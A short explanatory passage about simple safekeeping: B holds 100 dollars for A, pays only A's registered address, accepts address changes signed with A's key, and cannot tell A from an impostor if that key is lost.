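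For simple safekeeping, the list needs only A's address, and B can ignore any message asking it to pay someone else. A can change the address by signing the request with its key. But if A loses that key, B has no safe way to tell A from an impostor, and the 100 dollars may be stuck.
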